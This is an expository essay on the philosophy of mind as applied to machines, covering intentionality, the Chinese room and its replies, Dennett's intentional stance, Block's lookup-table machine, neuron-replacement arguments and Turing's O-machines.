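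### Conscious experience

Searle rejected all of these theories. He held that a state has original intentionality only if it is conscious or at least could be. The philosopher Terry Horgan drew the same conclusion from the Chinese room in 2013, writing that original intentionality requires states whose felt character is itself directed at something. On Searle's view, a thinker is in error when the world does not match what she has in mind. Someone who believes it is raining knows what would have to be true for her to be right.

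On this view, a machine's symbols can't be about anything in their own right unless the machine is conscious, even if it has cameras. The view also implies the opposite of Dretske's conclusion about Swampman. If brains cause experience, an exact copy of a brain will cause it too, so Swampman can think about hamburgers as soon as he exists.

The view is attractive because people seem to know what they mean without investigating their ancestors or their surroundings. But Putnam argued in 1981 that they can't get meaning from experience alone. He imagined a brain that has always been in a vat, with a computer feeding it the experiences of an ordinary life. It has never seen or handled a vat, so its word "vat" doesn't refer to vats, however much its experience resembles ours.

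The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another difficult case. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you answer 12, but you consciously experienced hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. Everything you did fits the question about 5 and 7, and it is hard to believe that the stray experience determined what you meant. Dennett complained that Searle had confused meaning with consciousness of meaning. Syntax might still produce meaning even if it can't produce consciousness of meaning.

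### The symbol for infinity

Horses and hamburgers reflect light into eyes and cameras, but nothing infinite has ever acted on anyone's senses. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised the general problem in "Mathematical Truth" (1973). If "there are three primes between 10 and 18" should be read the same way as "there are three horses in the field", it is about objects called numbers. But numbers have no location and cause nothing. If knowing about a thing requires some causal connection with it, nobody could know anything about numbers, yet people plainly do. Benacerraf was writing mainly about knowledge, but the same problem arises in explaining how anyone can think about numbers at all.

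Dretske's definition says that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability of that was less than 1 beforehand. A mathematical truth could not have been otherwise, so its probability was already 1, and no signal can carry it. By this standard neither SymPy's output nor a mathematician's lecture carries the information that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6. Fodor's account starts from what causes a symbol, but infinity never causes "infinity" in the way that horses cause "horse". And natural selection can't have favoured ancestors who responded to infinitely many things over those who responded to very many, since nobody ever encountered infinitely many things.

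Causal theories therefore can't exclude the algebra program merely because it has no causal contact with infinity. That would exclude every mathematician too.

Perhaps people can build the idea of infinity from simpler ideas, as in Harnad's zebra example. Nobody has met an endless road, but people have seen roads, queues and days come to an end, so they could combine "end" with "not". That leaves the meaning of "not" to be explained, and "not" doesn't name anything one can point to. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) observes that grounding in Harnad's sense concerns reference to physical things and wasn't meant to solve the problem of aboutness in general. The obvious explanation of what "not" means is its role in people's reasoning.

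Experience doesn't obviously do better at explaining how we can think about infinity. Descartes noted that we can reason about a figure with a thousand sides but can't picture it differently from one with ten thousand. Someone who imagines a road running to the horizon pictures only a finite stretch of it. A supporter of Horgan could reply that thinking of infinity has a felt character of its own, apart from any picture, but not everyone who looks for it finds it.

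The role theory suits mathematics much better. In 1965 Benacerraf pointed out that mathematicians can define the number 3 as a set with three members or as a set with only one, and arithmetic comes out the same. He concluded that what matters about 3 is its place among the other numbers. If so, having more than one interpretation is less of a problem for a rule-governed system in arithmetic than in a conversation about hamburgers. The role theory also sensibly implies that using "walrus" instead of `oo` in the program does not change the symbol's meaning, because its role stays the same.

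SymPy's `oo` certainly has part of the role that "infinity" has for people. The program treats ordinary numbers as smaller than `oo`, adds 1 to it without effect, uses it as the end of a range and finds limits with it. But several parts are missing:

- Nothing connects its rule that ∞ − ∞ is undefined with the reason for the rule, which a person can give.
- No connection leads from `oo` to counting as something one does, so the program can't conclude that a person who sets out to count all the whole numbers will never finish.
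- It has no links to "for ever", "endless" or "the last one", which allow people to carry the idea from a sum to a promise or a queue.
- It can't notice that a rule about infinity has led it astray and then revise the rule.

On a role theory, then, `oo` has only a small part of the meaning of "infinity" because it has too few connections to other ideas. The program's lack of a camera matters little, and a bigger program could have more of these connections.

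### Whether people's meaning is derived too

Even if a program had the whole role, someone could object that people designed it, so any meaning it had would be theirs. Dennett attacked this argument with the example of a drinks machine. An American machine goes into a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter, and sometimes when someone inserts a worthless metal disc. Accepting the disc counts as a mistake only because the owners want quarters. Suppose they ship the machine to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, coins it can't distinguish from American quarters. Once its new owners adopt it for that purpose, Q signals a quarter-balboa and accepting an American quarter is the mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

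Fodor, Searle and Dretske could agree, since they think such a machine has only derived intentionality. Dennett claims that people are no different. He imagined someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect her in the meantime. It has to find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans and bargain with other robots. If the robot's states have only derived meaning because it exists to keep her alive, the same seems true of human beings. The biologist Richard Dawkins described them as machines that natural selection shaped to preserve genes, and genes have no intentions of their own. Dennett concluded that derived intentionality is the only kind there is.

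The comparison is good, but it doesn't quite support that conclusion. Unlike the readers of a printed word, natural selection doesn't use or interpret anything, so a thought that exists because of natural selection needn't have borrowed its meaning from anyone. The comparison does show that being designed for a purpose, or something like it, doesn't prevent a system from having thoughts of its own, since where a state came from is a separate matter from what its meaning depends on now.

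The deeper disagreement is about whether there is always a fact about what someone means. Dennett imagined a tribe that uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a different explosive gas, and they call it "glug" too. Dennett thought there need not be an answer to whether they are mistaken, because nothing in their past or surroundings settles whether "glug" meant methane or a wider class of gases. According to Dennett, Searle, Fodor and Dretske believe that a further fact settles it, even if nobody can discover that fact. Dennett thought we interpret people in the same way we interpret drinks machines, and that an interpretation succeeds when it helps us predict what they will do.

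One can reject that view and still think that machines have meaning of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room" because of where it is. A listener who thought the sentence was about another robot would be mistaken, like someone who took a photograph of Turing to be of someone else. In both cases a causal connection determines what the thing is about, not anyone's interpretation. The photograph understands nothing, so having this kind of aboutness falls far short of having a mind. But it counts against Egnor's claim that programmers and users supply all the meaning in a computation.

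## Attributing beliefs to machines because it predicts what they do

If Dennett is right that to have beliefs is to be successfully interpretable as having them, we can tell whether a machine has beliefs by checking whether treating it as a believer helps us predict what it does. We don't need a theory of how its symbols get their meaning.

### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who invented the term "artificial intelligence", applied this approach to a household thermostat in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). The thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He added that it had no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo. Searle recalls asking McCarthy what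 his thermostat believed and getting the same three beliefs in reply, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024).

McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is also useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He gave some rough criteria for a good set of beliefs:

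- It contains the obvious consequences of the beliefs in it.
- It changes sensibly, as new beliefs come from observation, from messages or from old beliefs.
- It is as consistent as possible.
- Together with the machine's goals, it accounts for what the machine does.
- It includes whatever the machine asserts, unless we also ascribe a reason for lying.
- Where necessary, it includes beliefs about the machine itself, such as that it doesn't know how to do something.
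- It is no larger than it needs to be.

The last criterion excludes stones, since a stone that never does anything needs no beliefs to account for its behaviour.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to mention beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. He thought attributing beliefs was more useful for complicated systems. Even a programmer with a complete listing of a program may be unable to observe its current state, and simulating it might be a billion times too slow. If a shared computer won't run a user's job, it can help to ask whether the system "believes" that the user's quota is used up. When the upstairs of McCarthy's own house overheated, he wondered which of two thermostats had a false belief, but neither did because the fault was a stuck valve.

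Searle thought the thermostat refuted the theory. The study of the mind, he wrote, starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He argued that real beliefs can be nervous, dogmatic or superstitious, and that a theory that attributes beliefs to a piece of metal on the wall can't explain what distinguishes a mind from a liver. McCarthy had a partial answer, since he ascribed mental qualities one at a time. He never claimed that a thermostat had a mind, and he even said that it need not understand the concept "too cold". But a belief that can be held without understanding its concepts has so little in common with a person's belief that Searle could reasonably doubt whether the word means the same thing in both cases.

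### Three ways to predict a chess move

Dennett turned the method into a general theory. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what something will do. Suppose you are playing against a chess program and leave a knight undefended as bait. If the program takes the knight, it will lose a rook two moves later.

From the *physical stance*, you would record the state of every transistor in the computer and use the laws of physics to work out what will appear on the screen. This would work in principle, but nobody could do it in practice.

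From the *design stance*, you assume that the machine works as its designers intended and predict its move by working through its program. Say the program looks four moves ahead, counts a knight as 3 points and a rook as 5, and chooses the move with the best score against your best replies. Taking the knight loses the rook, so it scores 3 − 5 = −2. A quiet move that loses nothing scores 0, so the program will make the quiet move.

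To take the *intentional stance* toward a chess program, you treat it as a rational agent and give it the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation. If you assume that it wants to win and knows it would lose a rook by taking the knight, you can predict that it will leave the knight alone, without knowing anything about its code.

The stances fail in different circumstances. If you spill coffee into the computer, you need physics to predict what happens next. If the trap takes six moves to spring, a perfectly rational player would decline the knight, but this program will take it because it looks only four moves ahead. You can predict that mistake from the design stance but not from the simplest form of the intentional stance. Still, Dennett pointed out that even when the intentional stance can't identify a single move, it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

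The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether the operator of Turing's paper chess machine is playing chess or the whole system is. The stance also suggests an answer to this question. Attributing beliefs about rooks helps to predict the moves, but an operator who doesn't know chess has no such beliefs. On Dennett's view, the beliefs would therefore belong to the whole system, which is also where defenders of the systems reply attribute the understanding of Chinese.

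Whether a program plays chess is a separate question from whether it believes anything. Denis (2026) observes in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* that a simulated storm produces no rain, but a program that makes legal chess moves is really playing chess. He argues that a conversation with a language model can be real in the same way, even if the model doesn't understand it.

### What SymPy "knows"

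Dennett saw that his strategy of predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires might apply to everything. The lectern in his lecture room could count as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but the attribution adds nothing, because everyone already knew that it would and Dennett had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit.

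Suppose someone says that SymPy knows that the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges, meaning that its running total approaches a finite value. A user who has never read the code can infer that the program won't return infinity for this series, or for the same series without its first term. The description applies equally to Maple, whatever its code looks like. McCarthy similarly argued that thermostats can all have the same three beliefs even though they measure temperature in different ways.

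A programmer who has read SymPy's code gains much less from attributing beliefs to it. The rule for powers gives the exact sum, which already implies that the sum is finite. Saying that the program also *knows* this doesn't help the programmer predict anything more.

The attribution can also suggest false predictions. SymPy would return π²/9, or about 1.10, if someone changed one number in its formula for ζ. Anyone who knew what it means for this series to converge could see that the answer was wrong, because the first two terms add up to 1.25 and the rest are positive. SymPy's supposed knowledge does not include this obvious consequence, so the attribution does poorly on McCarthy's first criterion.

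Attributing a belief to a machine is therefore useless if someone has tailored the belief to behaviour they already expected, or if they have an equally simple rule that covers the same cases. It is worse than useless if it leads to false predictions. "SymPy knows that the series converges" is helpful shorthand for a user, useless to someone reading the relevant lines of code, and misleading to anyone who expects the program to notice a bad answer.

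### Useful fictions or real patterns

If people attribute beliefs because it is useful, the beliefs might be only convenient fictions. Protevi (2016) notes in his course material that philosophers usually call Dennett an "instrumentalist", someone who treats beliefs as tools for prediction. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage in which Dennett described a consensus he saw emerging among philosophers who think that having a belief depends on interpretation. The consensus was that, strictly speaking, "there are no such things as beliefs", although we can hardly do without talking about them.

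In *True Believers*, Dennett called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one that people can detect only from the intentional stance. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it successfully predicts behavior is a matter of fact.

Dennett defended this with an example he credited to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who are brilliant physicists can predict everything people do by tracking particles, so they don't need to attribute beliefs or desires to people. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, with different movements and the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see what these ways have in common, he argued, they have missed a real pattern.

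The pattern also explains how people can predict so much from little information. Mrs Gardner's husband telephones, and she asks him to pick up some wine on his way home with his boss. Anyone listening can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. To make the same prediction, a Martian would have to calculate every turn and near miss on the way.

Dennett called his position a "milder sort of realism". He distinguished the pattern in people's behaviour from a possible second pattern in their brains, with a separate internal state for each belief. He thought some version of the second pattern probably existed, but said that doubting it was no reason to doubt the first. That suggests a way to reconcile the two texts, since people could have beliefs in the sense that matters for prediction even if their heads contained no separate item for each one. He held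 that there may be no fact about exactly what people believe when the pattern in their behaviour breaks down, as it does when they deceive themselves.

On this view, a thermostat differs from a person enormously, but only in degree. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. Dennett imagined giving it an eye to spot people shivering, enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition would make it harder to use the device for anything but heating rooms. McCarthy compared finding the right beliefs to breaking a cipher, where a very short message may have two solutions but a longer one almost never does. Dennett added that a device's actual connections help determine what its states are about, so a thermostat's belief is about a particular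 boiler because the thermostat is attached to that boiler.

### The other minds reply

In the *other minds reply*, some of Searle's critics argued that what other people say and do is our only evidence that they understand Chinese. If a computer can pass the same tests, the critics concluded, we have to credit it with understanding too.

Searle answered that the question is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He argued that it can't be just computation and its results, because those can occur without any mental state. He was right to separate a state from the evidence for it. A rash may be a doctor's only evidence of measles, but having measles isn't the same as having a rash. However, his claim that the computation can occur without the mental state depends on the Chinese room, so it won't persuade anyone who accepts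 the systems reply.

A critic can also ask why it matters whether a mental state is present if behaviour would be the same either way. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes functionalists who would still regard a friend as intelligent even if they discovered a crowd of tiny people operating his head. They hold that an internal difference is irrelevant if it could never affect behaviour.

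This argument is persuasive if nobody could detect the difference by any means, since the claim that one system understands and the other doesn't would then explain nothing. But a difference that doesn't show in behaviour may still be easy to find. For example, somebody can open the friend's head and see the crowd, and the man in the Chinese room can tell which language he understands, although the people reading his answers can't.

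Searle agreed that we would find it irresistible to attribute mental states to a robot that behaved just like a person, as long as we knew nothing else about it. He thought we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. But Dennett's Martians can account for human behaviour without mentioning beliefs, and people still have beliefs. Searle attributed mental states to dogs and apes partly because their bodies are made of similar stuff to ours. That similarity is good evidence that dogs have minds, but a robot's different material isn't evidence that it has no mind unless the material matters.

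### A machine that looks up every answer

Block wanted to show that behaviour can't settle whether something is intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason. He began by removing the human judge from the Turing test, because judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program, ELIZA, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considered a stricter standard, the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say.

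He then described a machine that would meet this standard for an hour. A huge team of programmers lists every possible conversation of that length in which one side's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

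Even a tiny version needs a large table. If people could say only ten things and spoke three times, the programmers would have to store 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 replies. For real English, Block started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. Storing just one reply to each remark would shrink the table, because only the person's fifty sentences would vary, but it would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

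Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it in the table. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man seems to play brilliantly, but he doesn't need to know anything about strategy. If Block is right, two systems can be capable of the same responses but differ in intelligence because of how they produce them.

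On Block's account, a machine can be intelligent without working like a person. He allowed that Martians with quite different mental processes could be intelligent, and that a machine which learned and solved problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. SymPy does more than his table machine, since it can calculate ζ(1000) although no programmer stored the answer. His argument doesn't refute strong AI, because supporters of strong AI can agree that the table machine runs the wrong program.

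### Whether the table's size matters

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Dennett made a version of it in 1978, in response to an early draft of Block's paper. Newell and Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. According to Block, Dennett accepted that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly, provided the system avoids such an explosion. The table doesn't, so on this definition the machine isn't intelligent.

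Block replied that the definition now includes a condition on what happens inside the system, which is what he had set out to prove. He also thought the condition was unclear. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify, perhaps with a smaller table and some of ELIZA's tricks, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might fail. He said the physical impossibility of his machine didn't matter, because a claim about what intelligence *is* must hold in imaginary cases too.

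Block is right about the definition, but Dennett's point is still a good reason to trust behaviour as evidence. A machine that could talk sensibly for an hour about anything would have to use a much more efficient method than looking up whole conversations. Dennett argued similarly in *True Believers* that brains must have some efficient way of representing the world, because they are finite but can learn new words and behaviour almost without limit.

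Successful prediction is weaker evidence that a machine has beliefs when its field is narrow enough for it to look up answers in a table. Chess programs, for example, can consult tables that give the outcome of every position with seven or fewer pieces on the board. From the intentional stance, a program using these tables plays like someone who wants to win and sees everything, but it is looking up the result.

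Avoiding the explosion wouldn't satisfy Block. He imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movement of every particle in your body. It doesn't need a growing table, because it can keep solving the same equations for years. Block thought it would only be computing trajectories, even when its answers were good philosophy, but he admitted that he had only sketched an argument for this. His verdict is much less obvious here than it was for the table, because he can no longer object that the processing is too simple. The computer works out each answer from a model of everything that happens in your brain.

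## From the material brain to a thinking machine

People who expect computers to think often begin with the brain. It is made of matter and it thinks, so matter in a machine should be able to think too. This short version skips several premises. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Human brains are material, and they produce minds.
2. So some material system has a mind.
3. Whether a system has a mind depends on how its parts are organised, not on what they consist of.
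4. The organisation that matters is computable, meaning that some program can reproduce it.
5. Running that program produces a mind and doesn't merely model one.
6. So a computer running the right program would have a mind.

Egnor rejects the starting point, at least for abstract thought, which he says no material organ can produce. Penrose denies that any program could reproduce what the brain does. Searle accepts that brains produce minds, and even that a computer could simulate a brain, but he denies that running the simulation would produce a mind.

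The first two lines of the argument establish that some machine could think, provided that "machine" includes people. Any conclusion about computers depends on the three premises that follow.

### Searle's thinking machines

Searle accepted that machines can think, though readers sometimes take him for an opponent of thinking machines in general. In his 1990 article, he defined a machine as a physical system that can perform certain functions, a definition that covers people, and wrote that "of course machines can think". He added that it might be possible to make a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes, but that nobody yet knew. In his 1980 paper, he wrote that "only a machine could think, and only very special kinds of machines" (quoted in Bishop and Nasuto 2026, *From Maps to Metabolism*), by which he meant brains and anything with equivalent causal powers.

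His example of such a power was thirst. A peptide called angiotensin II makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire, and their firing causes at least some kinds of thirst. Searle thought all mental states arise this way, from specific processes in specific tissue. An artificial brain would therefore need causal powers at least equal to the brain's. He compared it to an electric motor that has to drive a car as fast as a petrol engine does. The motor must deliver the same power but can work quite differently.

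This requirement excludes very little until somebody says which of the brain's causal powers count. Brains weigh about 1.4 kilograms and warm the skull, for example, but an artificial mind presumably needn't do either. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, thought that what matters about the brain's chemistry is the information it carries. If she is right, a computer might have all the relevant powers. Searle thought otherwise because of the Chinese room, so his appeal to causal powers isn't an independent argument.

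### Leibniz's mill

Like Egnor, the philosopher James Ross denied that matter can think. He argued that no physical process is definite enough to be a piece of formal reasoning. In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland dismiss in a sentence the older objection that thinking goes on in an immaterial soul. They call it implausible on both evolutionary and explanatory grounds, and observe that it had almost no effect on research in artificial intelligence. Egnor could fairly reply that they give little argument for dismissing it.

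Believing in something beyond matter also doesn't settle whether a computer could be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) cites Chalmers's argument that even if consciousness is something beyond the physical, a law of nature might connect it to the right computational organisation. A computer with that organisation would then be conscious too.

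Leibniz argued that a visitor to his mill would find nothing that explains a perception, so perception must belong to a simple substance, something without parts, and never to a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a visitor to a brain enlarged to the size of a mill would likewise see at most squirts of neurotransmitter. The argument therefore counts against thinking brains as much as against thinking machines, so Searle can't use it, since he holds that brains think.

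The usual reply is that a whole can have properties its parts lack. No single water molecule is liquid, for example. A mill-sized machine for the letter game would add, even though it would contain only beads moving along strings and a visitor might see nothing that looked like a sum.

Leibniz's complaint, however, was that nothing in the mill *explains* perception, which is a stronger claim than that no part of it perceives. We can explain why a collection of molecules flows and why a set of rules for beads yields sums, but nobody can yet explain in the same way why a collection of neurons has experiences. The mill therefore illustrates an unsolved problem about consciousness well. It is a poor argument about competent performance, because someone who knows a machine's design can often explain its answers in full. It also doesn't prove that consciousness has no mechanical explanation, since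 a visitor who doesn't know what to look for might fail to recognize one.

### Water pipes and the luminous room

Schank's programs worked with scripts and sentences, which don't obviously resemble anything in the brain. Some of Searle's critics therefore imagined a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. According to this *brain simulator reply*, a computer running the program would process information just as the speaker does, and so would understand Chinese.

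Searle answered with a version of the room in which the man operates a huge system of water pipes and valves, arranged like the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. The program tells him which valves to open. Searle thought it obvious that nothing there understands Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Searle's grounds have changed. The man's ignorance of Chinese matters less now, because he only helps move the water. Searle is relying on the feeling that plumbing can't understand anything, which repeats Leibniz's argument about the mill. The futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that the same feeling would count against people, since a brain works by changing the concentrations of chemicals that are meaningless in themselves. Pinker cited a science fiction story in which aliens learn that human heads are full of meat and refuse to believe that humans think.

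Searle made a similar argument about neural networks. He imagined a gym full of people who speak only English, acting as the network's units and passing signals to one another until they produce the right Chinese answers. The Churchlands suggested that a big enough gym might have mental features its members lack. Searle granted this was possible but said it had nothing to do with computation, because one man working step by step can carry out any computation the gym can. So if computing doesn't give him an understanding of Chinese, it doesn't give the gym one either.

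His answer works against someone who thinks only the computation matters, meaning which results follow from which inputs. It is weaker against someone who thinks the arrangement of causes also matters. In the gym, thousands of people affect one another at once, much as neurons do. The lone man replaces all of them with entries in a notebook, and that may leave out something important.

The Churchlands' main reply was the *luminous room*, the case of the man waving a magnet in the dark that Pinker later borrowed. Churchland and Churchland set it just after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves, and gave his imaginary opponent an argument modelled on Searle's:

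1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces alone neither amount to luminance nor guarantee it.
4. So electricity and magnetism neither amount to light nor guarantee it.

The dark room seems to support the third premise, but the man is moving his magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly. If Maxwell had insisted that the room was full of very feeble light, people would have laughed at him. The Churchlands thought he should have replied that the premise assumes what his opponent wants to prove, that the dark room shows nothing about light, and that only further research could settle the matter. They recommended the same reply to Searle's argument. They added that Bishop Berkeley had found it unintelligible that sound could be waves in the air, and that even in the twentieth century some people could not imagine how lifeless matter could make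 up a living thing.

The example shows that being unable to imagine something is weak evidence that it's impossible. But it doesn't make the idea that manipulating symbols could amount to thinking as credible as Maxwell's theory. Maxwell had calculated how fast electromagnetic waves would travel, and the result matched the measured speed of light. Nobody had a comparable result about symbols and meaning. The Churchlands were themselves doubtful about programs that follow explicit rules. They expected more from networks that resemble the brain, which handles millions of signals at once and feeds many of its results back to earlier stages.

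Searle had objected that symbols have no physical powers, but he said that computers do. He wrote that his own computer gave off heat and a humming noise, and that there was no logical reason why a computer couldn't also give off consciousness. He considered the idea scientifically hopeless, but said the Chinese room was not meant to refute it. So by his own account, the argument leaves open whether a digital computer could think because of what it is made of.

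### Replacing the brain piece by piece

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied to Searle in 1980 with a thought experiment in which chips gradually replace the cells of your brain. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the cell it replaced did. If Searle were right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would go on speaking as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it", which he thought was absurd.

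The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines this story with the Chinese room. A patient's neurons fail one after another, and surgeons fit an artificial neuron beside each dead one. Whenever a signal reaches an artificial neuron, a light goes on in Searle's room. He sets valves and switches according to his instructions, and a radio link makes the artificial neuron release the right chemicals. If it releases them just as the old neuron did, the rest of the patient's nervous system carries on as before. Eventually Searle is operating the whole brain. Would the patient notice, and if so, when?

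Chalmers developed such cases into two arguments about conscious experience. Suppose that neurons produce experience and chips don't. Then, as chips replace the patient's neurons, his experience either vanishes when one particular neuron is replaced, which would be strangely abrupt, or fades. Halfway through the fading, he looks at a ripe tomato and has only the faintest experience of red. But everything that controls his speech and judgement works as before, so he says that the tomato is bright red and sincerely believes that it looks that way. He is attentive and reasonable, but wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers found such *fading qualia* ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience) very implausible.

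In the *dancing qualia* argument, surgeons leave a piece of the patient's brain in place, install a chip version next to it and connect both to a switch. If the two versions produced different experiences, flicking the switch might make the tomato he sees change from red to blue and back. He would never remark on the change, because his judgements would stay the same. Chalmers concluded that a system with the same organisation would have the same experience, whatever it is made of.

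Both arguments assume that a chip can copy everything about a neuron that affects its neighbours. Bishop and Nasuto describe how much that might include. The molecule ATP powers the pumps that allow a neuron to fire. It also acts as a signal outside the cell, where it breaks down into adenosine, which dampens later activity. A neuron's response therefore depends partly on how active it has been, and a chip that ignored this would not be a true copy.

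Chalmers also assumes that a large change in someone's experience would affect what they notice and believe. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, say only that it is difficult to explain how experience could change while everything in the system that might register the change stayed the same. Someone who thinks experience can change without judgement changing may accept that difficulty and still allow that the patient's experience fades.

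If both assumptions hold, the arguments support the premise that organisation matters and substance doesn't, but they don't extend to a computer program. The patient ends up with billions of chips, wired together like neurons and all working at once. An ordinary processor that kept a list of simulated neurons and updated them a few at a time would be a different kind of system.

Pylyshyn's version is about meaning, and theories of meaning give him some support. Dretske held that a state is about something because of what it came to indicate through learning. The patient has seen and eaten hamburgers, and each chip takes over a job that his neurons acquired through that experience, so there is no obvious point at which his word "hamburger" would lose its meaning. Dretske would treat an identical brain of chips built from scratch like Swampman, because it would have no history of learning.

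### Material but not computable

A brain could be entirely material and still do something that no digital computer can reproduce. This is because, as Turing proved in 1936, some well-defined problems have no general method of solution. One is determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

Suppose that a program, H, always answered this question correctly. Someone could then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. D runs for ever if H answers yes, and stops if H answers no. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if H answers that it won't, and runs for ever if H answers that it will. Either way H is wrong, so no program like H can exist.

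In his doctoral thesis of 1938, Turing nevertheless considered machines that could answer such questions. Copeland explains in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* that an *O-machine* is an ordinary Turing machine with an extra part, an "oracle". The machine writes a question on its tape, marks where the question begins and ends, and enters a special state. The oracle then puts the machine into one of two other states, which stand for 1 and 0, and the program continues from there. Turing didn't say how an oracle might do this.

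With an oracle for the stopping question, a machine could settle problems that mathematicians have worked on for centuries. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It is easy to write a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops only if it finds an exception. If the oracle answered that this program never stops, the conjecture would be true.

Nobody has built an O-machine, and perhaps nobody could, but Copeland argues that the concept of matter doesn't rule one out. Physicists and mathematicians have speculated for decades about physical processes that no Turing machine can simulate. Scientists would have to find out whether any exist and whether the brain uses one.

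Many writers have thought that logic had already shown that a computer could simulate the brain. The *Church–Turing thesis* is that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person can calculate with pencil and paper by following exact instructions. Copeland criticizes Searle for taking it to cover anything that can be described precisely as a series of steps, and for inferring that a computer could simulate the brain. The Churchlands wrote that a standard computer with the right program and enough time and memory can compute "any rule-governed input-output function". But no standard computer can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, even though there is a definite answer in each case.

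If the brain were an O-machine, functionalism could still be true, because a mind would still depend on what its parts do and not on what they are made of. The Chinese room would not count against this kind of functionalism. The man can stand in for an ordinary computer because he can carry out each of its steps by hand, but he couldn't carry out the oracle's step. Penrose would reject even this version of functionalism. He argues from Gödel's theorem that no Turing machine can simulate mathematical understanding, and he thinks his argument also applies to O-machines.

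Copeland shows that a material thing need not be computable, but he gives no evidence that the brain is uncomputable. Behaviour alone couldn't provide conclusive evidence. Everything a person says in a lifetime is finite, and any finite list of questions and answers is computable because a program can store the list, as Block's imaginary table does. To show that the brain does something uncomputable, scientists would have to find out how it works.

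### Storms and sums

Even if a program could reproduce everything relevant about the brain, Searle would say that the result was only a simulation. A program could simulate the peptides in the hypothalamus down to the last synapse, just as it could simulate petrol burning in an engine or a stomach digesting pizza. But simulated petrol cannot power a car, and nobody expects to get wet in a pool of ping-pong balls that represent water molecules. He thought that people made an exception for the mind because they were dualists without realising it. They treated the mind as so separate from the body that it could run on any hardware.

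The obvious reply is that simulating some things produces the real thing. A program that simulates a pocket calculator gives real sums, which one can use to fill in a tax return. Searle and Dretske would deny that even the original calculator added, but the simulated one can do everything the original did, because a sum is correct whatever produces it. A simulated storm lacks the water and wind that a real storm must have. The dispute is about whether thinking is more like a storm or more like a sum, and the example of the storm can't settle that.

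Kanai and Ma distinguish several senses in which a machine can simulate a brain. In the weakest sense, it does so only because its users read the numbers in its memory as voltages or firing rates. In a much stronger sense, which they call *intrinsic realisation*, the machine has physical parts of its own whose states affect one another as the brain's do, even when somebody interferes with them. Intrinsic realisation differs from duplication, which would also require the same biological material. One machine can be both a simulation for its users and an intrinsic realisation, so calling it a simulation doesn't show that anything is missing.

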